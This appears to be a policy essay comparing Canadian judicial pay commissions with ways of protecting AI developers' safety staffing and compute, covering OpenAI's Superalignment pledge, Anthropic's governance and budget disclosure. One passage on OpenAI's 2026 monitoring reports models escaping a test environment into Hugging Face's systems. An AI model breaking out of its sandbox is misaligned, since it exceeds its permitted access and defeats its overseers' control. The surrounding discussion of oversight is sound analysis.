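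The main argument against using a commission for court budgets is that they involve political choices. A deputy minister interviewed for the council's report gave labour relations and the building or closing of courthouses as examples, and feared that judges who took responsibility for them would look less independent. According to the report, the existing system already draws judges into politics. In 2001, for example, a new government in British Columbia threatened to close 24 of the province's 100 courthouses, and judges publicly resisted. Courts in more than 30 American states have gone further, claiming an inherent power to order payment of whatever money they reasonably need. A commission would at least spare judges from ruling on their own budgets.

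Officials also doubted that judges could manage a court. The report answers that judges lack experience because governments have never let them gain it, and that the chief executive would do most of the managing. This answer is reasonable, but the report's evidence of support for its plan is weaker because the enthusiasm came mostly from judges, who would gain control under it.

A salary commission's methods may not suit operating budgets. The council's own report expresses doubt that a body with the same structure could handle matters beyond pay, and suggests a broader membership. A commission can compare judges' pay, a single figure, with what other people earn, but an operating budget has hundreds of parts, and the right amount depends on how efficiently the court works. If a commission recommended more money whenever filings rose, courts would have less reason to look for savings such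 as the Federal Court's switch to compulsory electronic filing. Wagner, too, thinks money won't solve all the courts' problems.

The Bar Association called the salary commission "a proven model" less than seven months after Ottawa had rejected the commission's entire recommended raise. If the government treated a report on operating budgets the same way, the courts would have an independent estimate of their needs but no additional clerks. The proposal would still be an improvement, because twenty years after the council's report, Canada has no independent national body to assess what its courts need.

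### Why protecting researchers' pay would not be enough

Suppose a developer copied the Canadian rule exactly and protected the salaries of its 60 safety researchers, who share 2,000 chips. Over the next year, 15 of them leave and the company doesn't replace them. It also cuts the team's allocation to 900 chips. The team is now a quarter smaller, and each remaining researcher has 20 chips instead of 33. The company has still followed the rule, because nobody's salary has fallen.

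Protecting only salaries could make the shortage of compute worse. If a safety budget of $100 million consists of $40 million in salaries and $60 million in compute, an even cut of 10 percent takes $6 million from compute. If salaries are protected, the whole $10 million comes from compute, which falls by almost 17 percent.

An adapted rule therefore has to cover headcount and compute, and let the safety team decide how to use them once the company has assigned them. It also has to account for workload, since a budget adequate for four model releases a year may be far too small for twelve. Canada offers much less guidance on these questions than on pay, because its commissions have spent decades working out what judges should earn but have never had to recommend how many clerks a court needs. A commission on safety budgets would face a question closer to the one about clerks.

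## How safety staffing and compute are promised, measured and cut

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems that might one day be more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there, led the team. Less than a year later, both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Much of the argument since has been about what the 20% was a percentage of, a question that doesn't arise with a judge's salary.

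### Four readings of "20 percent"

One person familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year adding up to 20, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. People often shorten the pledge to "20 percent of OpenAI's compute", which suggests a share that grows with the company, but the pledge covered only compute "secured to date".

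The differences are large because the company was growing so fast. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled every year. The table shows how many chips safety work would get under each reading if OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and tripled that number every year. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

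| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% of the 2023 chips every year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1%, 2%, 2%, then 15% of the 2023 chips | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 20% of all chips every year | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 54,000 | 80,000 |

The last reading gives forty times as much compute as the second or third. The company would have a total of 400,000 chip-years over the four years, so 2,000 would be half a percent.

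Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given safety work 1 percent in the first year without breaking its promise, and nobody could show a breach before July 2027. Most of the compute would also come late, when it is likely to do the least good. In Gan's model, a schedule that provides extra safety compute early lowers the chance of a catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested.

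Among the rules Gan tested that hold the safety share constant, committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also makes models more capable. A company would therefore find little support in his results for defending vague wording on the ground that nobody knows in advance what safety research will need.

### What the team received

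Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's allocation was far smaller than it had expected from the pledge. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

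In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike supported their account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

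The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortages began. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the outset. If the first account is right, the team had less compute partly because its leader had fallen out with the chief executive. Canadian law tries to keep judges from depending on ministers in this way.

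When Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, a group of about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described an approach to safety with more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical work on future ones. This could justify moving compute from one kind of safety work to another. But they gave this reason after the team was broken up, and outsiders couldn't check whether the testing teams had received the compute that Superalignment had not.

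### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In the summer of 2024, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its compute pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said it was still upholding the pledge, which it had always meant to cover safety work throughout the company, not just one team's.

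The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". However, it promised the compute for the problem of keeping superintelligent AI under control. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions is safety work, but it does little to solve that problem. The reply to the senators widened the purpose as well as the list of teams, which made the promise much easier to keep.

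The reply also came a year after the pledge and more than two months after OpenAI disbanded the team. A Canadian court would not let a government justify departing from a commission's recommendation with reasons it first gave so late. OpenAI was under no such rule, and it appears never to have published how much of the 20 percent it has used, or for what.

### How a safety budget shrinks without an announcement

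A refused request leaves the official budget unchanged. If a team has 500 chips and needs 800 for a test, a manager who turns down the extra 300 hasn't cut anything. The manager may have a good reason for each refusal, and a pattern of refusals becomes visible only if someone records each request and its answer. Such a record at OpenAI would have settled much of what Kahn had to reconstruct from anonymous interviews.

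The queue for chips can also cut safety compute without anyone refusing a request. Suppose safety jobs on a 1,000-chip cluster get only the chips that more urgent jobs leave free. A test that needs 2,000 chip-days takes ten days if 200 chips are free, but forty if product work leaves only 50. A manager can cause this delay deliberately by moving safety jobs further down the queue, but increased sales can have the same effect.

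A safety team can shrink without an announced cut when managers don't replace people who leave. A team of 25 that loses a fifth of its members each year and hires nobody has 16 after two years. A hiring freeze may cover the whole company, as a province might cut everyone's pay, but it does more damage to a team that people are already leaving. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned in February 2026 and warned of risks. A resignation becomes a cut if the post stays empty or goes to another department.

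A developer can also raise its reported safety budget by changing what it counts. If it spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and another 3 percent on training its models to follow instructions more reliably, it can count both as safety and report 8 percent without running any more experiments. It could then cut the original safety work from 5 percent to 3 percent and still report an increase.

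This kind of relabelling isn't always dishonest, because some work serves both safety and product development. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that practical progress on safety has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His example is training models on people's judgments of the models' answers, which made early AI assistants possible. A company could record the cost of that training under safety, product development or both.

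Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address the reverse of this problem. They want to limit the compute companies spend on making models more capable, so they need a definition that still works if a company relabels its projects to avoid the limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They suggest that the exemption for narrow safety work could be dropped if it proves too hard to judge.

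A safety budget could leave out any work whose purpose is in doubt. But a developer would then get no credit for research that makes a model both safer and more useful, and might do less of it. A commission could reduce this problem by asking for separate figures for work that is only about safety and work with a mixed purpose. A company would then have to move projects between the two categories openly.

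### Reorganizations since 2024

OpenAI rearranged its safety teams again in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, who had run its safety systems for two years, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

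The dispute over the preparedness team began a few weeks later. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among senior people in existing teams at the end of July, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. In its denial, OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

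The two accounts agree about most of the arrangement but disagree about whether to call it a team. The label would matter less if OpenAI published how many people and chips worked on these risks before and after July. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the change cut these resources, increased them or left them the same.

A reasonable argument for combining safety with research is that safety staff who work alongside the people training a model learn about problems earlier and can influence the training. In 2024, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities", and Pachocki's view that the two advance together supports the same arrangement. But one manager now decides how to divide chips between safety and research, and the decision may never reach anyone outside the department. When the two are separate departments, a safety manager who loses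 an argument over chips can take it to the chief executive.

Merging teams would also make it harder for a commission to learn about cuts. Judges have an association that argues their case on pay, and it still exists after it loses. If an employer divides a safety team among five departments, nobody is left to report that the team's work has less compute than before.

OpenAI's reorganizations have received much more press attention than those of its rivals, but this doesn't show that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI protect their safety teams better. A company that reorganizes often under close scrutiny will look worse than one that never had a large safety team, or that dissolved one without press coverage. The February resignations at Anthropic are evidence about individual researchers, not about a change in how the company organizes its safety work.

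### Chips and shares

A safety team that gets 20 percent of a developer's 10,000 chips has 2,000. If the developer grows to 100,000 chips and cuts the team's share to 5 percent, the team has 5,000 chips, two and a half times as many, even though its share has fallen by three quarters.

The amount of compute is a better measure than the share for research on the inner workings of a small model, which needs the same number of chips whether the company owns 10,000 or 100,000. The amount is less informative for testing the company's newest model, because larger models take more compute to run. If each test now takes ten times as much compute, 5,000 chips can run only as many tests as 500 could before, a quarter of what the original 2,000 could run.

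Neither figure shows how safety research compares with the research that makes models more capable. At a company with 100,000 chips, a safety team with 5,000 would find it much harder to keep up if capabilities research used 80,000 chips than if it used 30,000. A commission concerned with the pace of development would therefore also need the ratio of safety compute to capabilities compute.

The choice of measure is urgent because compute spending is growing so fast. According to You's figures, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a fourfold increase every year. At that rate, a safety budget fixed in dollars loses three quarters of its share of compute spending each year. If Anthropic had reserved a fifth of its 2023 compute spending for safety, that would have been about $87 million, less than it now spends on compute in a day.

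Staff and compute need separate measures, because a share that is sensible for chips could be impossible for staff. A safety team could hardly hire four times as many people every year and train them properly. Counting chips is also an unreliable way to measure compute, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. A developer could cut its safety team's compute without changing the chip count by moving the team to older machines.

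### What developers disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its own work, including how it divides its compute. Safety took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI systems took about 12 percent.

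This figure is more informative than anything in Anthropic's share filing, but it covers a single week and uses the company's own definition of safety. It is also a percentage of research compute, not of all compute. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total would be 3 percent.

If the July week was typical, safety compute within research came to at most roughly $600 million that quarter, which is 6 percent of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute. The actual figure was presumably well below that, because the limit assumes research used all the compute. Safeguards that run while customers use the models might add to safety spending, and salaries, which the percentage leaves out, would too.

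Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. This implies that competition affects how Anthropic divides its compute now, though not that safety's share would rise under coordination. The company also plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside it and monitor measurements like these.

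Outsiders have little to compare with Anthropic's figure of 6 percent. The 5 percent safety share in Gan's model is an assumption. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what a developer's public report might look like, with 64 percent of compute going to capability research, 4 percent to other research, which includes safety, and 4 percent to classifiers that act as safeguards. The other research is 5.9 percent of all research compute in that example. This is close to Anthropic's figure but doesn't confirm it, because the example only illustrates a report.

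Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and computers can log what runs on them. Verifying how a company uses its chips still takes two checks, according to Lifland (2026) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that the company has no others.

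Lifland worries that a developer could do forbidden research on hidden chips, but hidden chips would also distort measurements of a safety budget. Suppose auditors can see 50,000 chips and confirm that 5,000 of them do safety work, so the safety share appears to be 10 percent. If the company has another 50,000 undeclared chips doing other work, the true share is 5 percent, even though every number the auditors checked was correct.

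An audit of this kind would give a commission and a developer an agreed set of figures to argue about. The federal government and Canada's judges obtained such figures for private lawyers' incomes only after jointly collecting new tax data. The audit would not establish whether the safety work was good or whether the amount was enough.

### OpenAI's spending on monitoring in 2026

OpenAI made large sacrifices for safety in the summer of 2026, which is evidence that developers don't always put products first. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skills when they got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, tests suggested that an unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

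According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring of models during training and testing, which uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models being monitored.

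This 20 percent differs from the 20 percent promised in 2023 in both purpose and base. OpenAI made the earlier promise for research into a long-term problem, while the monitoring protects its current work. The new figure is a percentage of the compute being monitored, so OpenAI needs about 20 more chips for every 100 chips' worth of activity that the system covers. If the system covered a tenth of the company's compute, it would add about 2 percent to the total, and if it covered half, about 10 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute the system covers.

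Even at the low end, this is a substantial cost for a company that doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. When OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, it extended the monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, and wrote that this came "with significant compute cost". OpenAI also slowed down while Anthropic, its closest rival, was arguing that its own safeguards were strong enough to carry on.

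Compute for monitoring is harder to erode than a fixed budget because it grows with the activity it covers. If OpenAI runs three times as many monitored tests, monitoring them takes three times as much compute, unless the company finds a method that uses less or narrows what the system covers. A manager who wanted to save compute would have to switch off monitoring somewhere, which is a more definite decision than letting a research team's share decline.

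The episode is weaker evidence about how a developer treats safety in an ordinary quarter. OpenAI acted after a public security breach and a worrying test result, when the risk to its own business was obvious. The Superalignment team could cite no comparable event, because it worked on a danger that had not yet arrived. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would continue to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but the company decides for itself what is needed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine and said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

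The spending on monitoring also coincided with the dispute over the preparedness team and with the departure of OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. Compute alone would have shown a commission that summer that the company was investing heavily in safety, though the commission might have concluded the opposite from staffing.

Restricting one model freed chips for others. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure systems, its allocation of chips to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 percent. They are broken down by model, not by purpose, so they don't show how much of the freed compute went to safety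 research. OpenAI did give safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new systems, while many other projects had to wait.

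## Where a developer's structure differs from a government's

Most of the differences between a developer and a government make the Canadian rule harder to apply to a company. One difference is speed. Canada's federal timetable allows thirteen months for a decision on judges' pay, while OpenAI cut the chips for models of Astra's class by more than half in a week when it moved Astra into more secure systems in the summer of 2026.

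### Safety staff have no secure tenure

Canada's judges are a separate branch of the state, so a government that dislikes their rulings can't dismiss them or merge their courts into the ministry of justice. A safety team is part of the company it checks, and its members report to the executives who set the team's budget. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where an employer can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason. Laws protect some staff who report dangers, but they don't protect a researcher whose project the managers no longer want to fund.

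Judges already had security of tenure when the Supreme Court required salary commissions, so the commissions closed a remaining gap in judicial independence. Protecting a safety team's budget at a developer would leave a larger gap. Suppose a commission secures 2,000 chips for a safety team whose tests have delayed two launches. Managers can still replace the team's leader with someone who prefers less awkward projects, and the team will then use all 2,000 chips without delaying any launches. A review of the budget alone would not detect the change.

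Judges can also sue over their pay without risking their jobs. A safety researcher who publicly disputed the company's reason for a cut would be contradicting their employer, and the people who told Kahn about OpenAI's compute shortages would speak only anonymously. A rule that relied on the safety team to complain would therefore miss many cuts.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A Canadian province can't repeal the 1997 ruling. Amending the Charter right that the ruling rests on would require the agreement of Parliament and at least seven of the ten provinces, representing at least half the country's population. A province could try to use the Charter's "notwithstanding" clause to suspend the right for five years at a time. But the Supreme Court also based judicial independence on the preamble to the 1867 constitution, which that clause doesn't cover.

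A developer's own board can usually amend its safety policy. Anthropic published one of the first such policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that it required stronger safeguards as models became more powerful. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too powerful for the safeguards in place. Supporters of such policies compared them to the ropes of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

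In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that governments had acted slowly on AI safety. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

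Anthropic gave a public reason, but no commission had considered the change beforehand and no reviewer could reject it afterwards. The reason would probably satisfy the first part of the Bodner test, because it concerns public safety as well as sales. It is harder to judge under the second part, which concerns the facts behind the reason. Rivals were certainly training more powerful models, but they had been doing that in 2023 too, so competition alone was not new. By the company's account, the prospect of governments holding everyone to similar limits had changed. Outsiders have no good way to check the company's claim that a pause would have made the world less safe.

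Critics still hold the decision against Anthropic. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports that the organizers cited the February decision. Critics can also point to OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in August 2026, which shows that a developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, though not that a company could sustain a long pause alone.

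Anthropic has not changed its position since. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. He thinks Anthropic wants any limits to apply to the whole industry, except for its existing promise to admit outside evaluators.

If Anthropic's rivals agree to slow down, critics can quote its published reason back to it. But giving a reason didn't prevent the change. A safety budget that rested on the same kind of policy would last only until the board found a good argument for amending the policy.

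### What directors owe, and to whom

In Canada, a court outside the government reviews the government's reasons for rejecting a commission's recommendations. The closest equivalent at a developer is the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. But the chief executive usually sits on the board too, and the other directors get most of their information from managers.

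OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant for businesses with a social purpose. Anthropic's directors must therefore balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the company's charter of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

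Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom than directors of a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. The board of a developer with this structure can keep chips on a safety test when a customer would pay more for them. It can also give the chips to the customer, because the law doesn't set how much weight each interest must get.

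Courts in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, rarely interfere with either choice. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Under Delaware's statute for public benefit corporations, directors also meet their duties if they made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

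The Bodner test is deferential too, but it requires a written response, and a Canadian government that gives no reasons loses in court. A board usually wins even without giving reasons. Suppose a board moves 2,000 chips from safety testing to a new customer. Under the Canadian rule, a judge would check whether the board's stated reason had a reasonable basis in fact. In Delaware, a shareholder would first have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or acted irrationally. The safety team and the public couldn't bring the case, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

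Delaware's courts are less forgiving when a board fails to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder had made a plausible case that the board had no system for receiving reports on food safety. An AI developer's directors could face a similar suit if they never received reports on the dangers of its models. The duty to monitor could help a safety team get the board's attention, but the directors could still listen to the team and then reassign its computer chips to other work.

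### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. In October 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees and one vacancy among the Trust's five seats. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

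Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) explains that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that receives the notice. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic could appoint her because the Trust's control of the board exempts the company from a Nasdaq rule requiring independent committee members.

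The government and the judiciary both help choose a salary commission's members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent on paper, because neither Anthropic's managers nor its safety team can vote on trustees, although the company's founders helped select the first ones. But trustees serve much shorter terms. A federal salary commissioner serves for four years even if they become unpopular, while a trustee who falls out with the other trustees may have only a few months left in their term.

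The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of the four seats needs additional approval. It can't itself stop a product launch or a budget cut. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing denies trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, which would presumably include dividing chips among teams. The Trust can influence a safety budget only by advising the company or choosing directors who will defend that budget.

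Even the Trust's majority on the board has been unreliable. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority. One of them resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He could have won a vote to move chips away from safety even if all three of the Trust's directors had opposed him. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months before the Trust's majority existed, so that decision did not test the majority either.

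Trustees receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Neither example would cover a cut to the safety budget. The directors they choose have much more access, since directors can normally inspect a company's records. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which would be a natural group to examine compute figures. The trustees may have other powers that outsiders don't know about, because the agreement governing the Trust had not been published by early October.

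Other people can also override the Trust. Under the early design described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that a supermajority of investors could end it. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees would do so through a special class of shares that has no financial value and votes only on limited matters. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) describes those votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

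The founders and employees may care more about safety than outside investors do, but they have more personal wealth in the company than any trustee does. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, though all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees came from AI research, which supports his view. They could judge whether managers had followed a fair process, but would need technical advice to judge whether a test would still work with half its chips.

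### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has controlled OpenAI's commercial company since October 2025. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the foundation owns 26 percent of the company's shares and can appoint and remove all of its directors. A non-profit has no shareholders, so its directors normally choose their own successors.

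The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The Trust has no comparable power. Unless the committee intervenes, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

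The committee is also less separate from the company than it looks, because many of the Foundation's directors sit on the commercial board as well. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a director only of the Foundation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer.

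Directors who sit on both boards can see the company's compute figures, but the committee has no published power to set or approve a safety budget. Its power over releases could still protect part of that budget. If the committee blocks a model's release until a test is complete, managers have a commercial reason to give the test the compute it needs. This would not protect research that no release depends on, such as the Superalignment team's work.

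A Canadian judge who rules against a government on pay keeps the job, but directors who overrule a developer's chief executive can lose theirs. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but he was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, but directors who want to overrule a chief executive on safety will remember what happened.

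The committee's powers are harder to change than a company policy because they are part of an agreement with California's attorney general. But they may not be permanent. One observer told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask to modify the agreement.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The new shareholders can't vote down the safety budget, because one special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general vote. That vote also decides the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill. According to the filing, investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing capacity, own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company in shares that carry no vote on general matters.

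Investors can still put pressure on managers through the share price. When it falls, employees who own shares lose money, and the company would raise less by selling new ones. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

That test may be some way off. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, well above the $70.7 billion it has to pay under its contracts in the twelve months after September 2026. The company is therefore unlikely to cut safety soon for lack of money, although cash can't immediately relieve a shortage of chips. Its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and if sales disappoint, managers will want as many chips as possible serving customers. Some suppliers also have contractual rights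 over financing and unpaid rent, but Zinner found no evidence that any had used them to influence Anthropic.

The listing also makes it much easier to sue. Under Delaware's statute, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need at least 2 percent of its shares to challenge how directors have balanced its purposes. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected, that stake would have been worth $30 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. An investor who thinks Anthropic spends too little or too much on safety could now afford to bring a case, but would face a deferential court either way.

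As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish quarterly accounts, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. This makes it riskier to publish a false figure for safety spending. But the accounts don't need a line for safety, so the risk of being sued also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements about it, or none.

The founders' control will eventually end. Their special share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. According to KSL, Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups of directors, each serving three-year terms. Shareholders would need more than one election to replace most of the directors, so the board would keep some protection from investors after the founders lose control.

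### Secret allocations that change in days

Cuts to judges' pay are public, but a developer can reassign chips without telling anyone outside the company. As Aprill says of corporate governance in general, outsiders struggle to judge how well it works because companies have to disclose little.

Cuts to a safety team's computing resources are even harder for outsiders to detect when they are brief. Suppose a safety team reserves 2,000 chips for a three-week test in May, but managers give the chips to a customer for those three weeks, then return them. If the company reports the team's allocation at the end of March and the end of June, both reports will show 2,000 chips even though the test never ran. A reviewer would need the usage records for the weeks in between.

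Canada's timetable would be too slow for an AI developer even with perfect information. At its recent rate of growth, Anthropic's compute spending would increase about fivefold in the fourteen months between the 2025 commission's report and the date set for the judges' hearing. The court would then be ruling on a safety budget set for a much smaller company.

### Where a company may do better

A company can also correct a mistake much faster than a government because it does not have to wait for a legislature to pass a bill. If a reviewer rejected a cut to the safety team's chips, the board could meet the same day and managers could return the chips within a week, allowing the team to resume its test.

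A developer can also choose a reviewer who understands the work. A reviewer like Kolter or Christiano could tell whether a test needs 2,000 chips, or whether it would be just as useful three weeks later. Such a reviewer would have less need to defer to managers than a Canadian court has to defer to a government. But many people with this knowledge have worked for a developer or hope to, so a company would have to check their financial interests as carefully as Anthropic checks those of its trustees.

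Safety researchers can leave more easily than judges. A judge who resigns over pay can return to private practice but can't do the same work for a competing court. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month to continue similar research. A developer that underfunds safety risks losing scarce experts to a competitor, and managers know this when they set the budget.

Pressure from staff who might leave helps safety only if those staff want more safety. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used this pressure to bring back the chief executive. Departures can also hurt the team that remains. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes its most determined critics. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders resigned.

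Investors can sell their shares, and Anthropic's public shareholders have little other influence. But managers can't tell from a falling share price what the sellers objected to. Some may think the company neglects safety, and others may think it turns away too many customers for the sake of safety.

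## Laws that already make developers give reasons or fund safety

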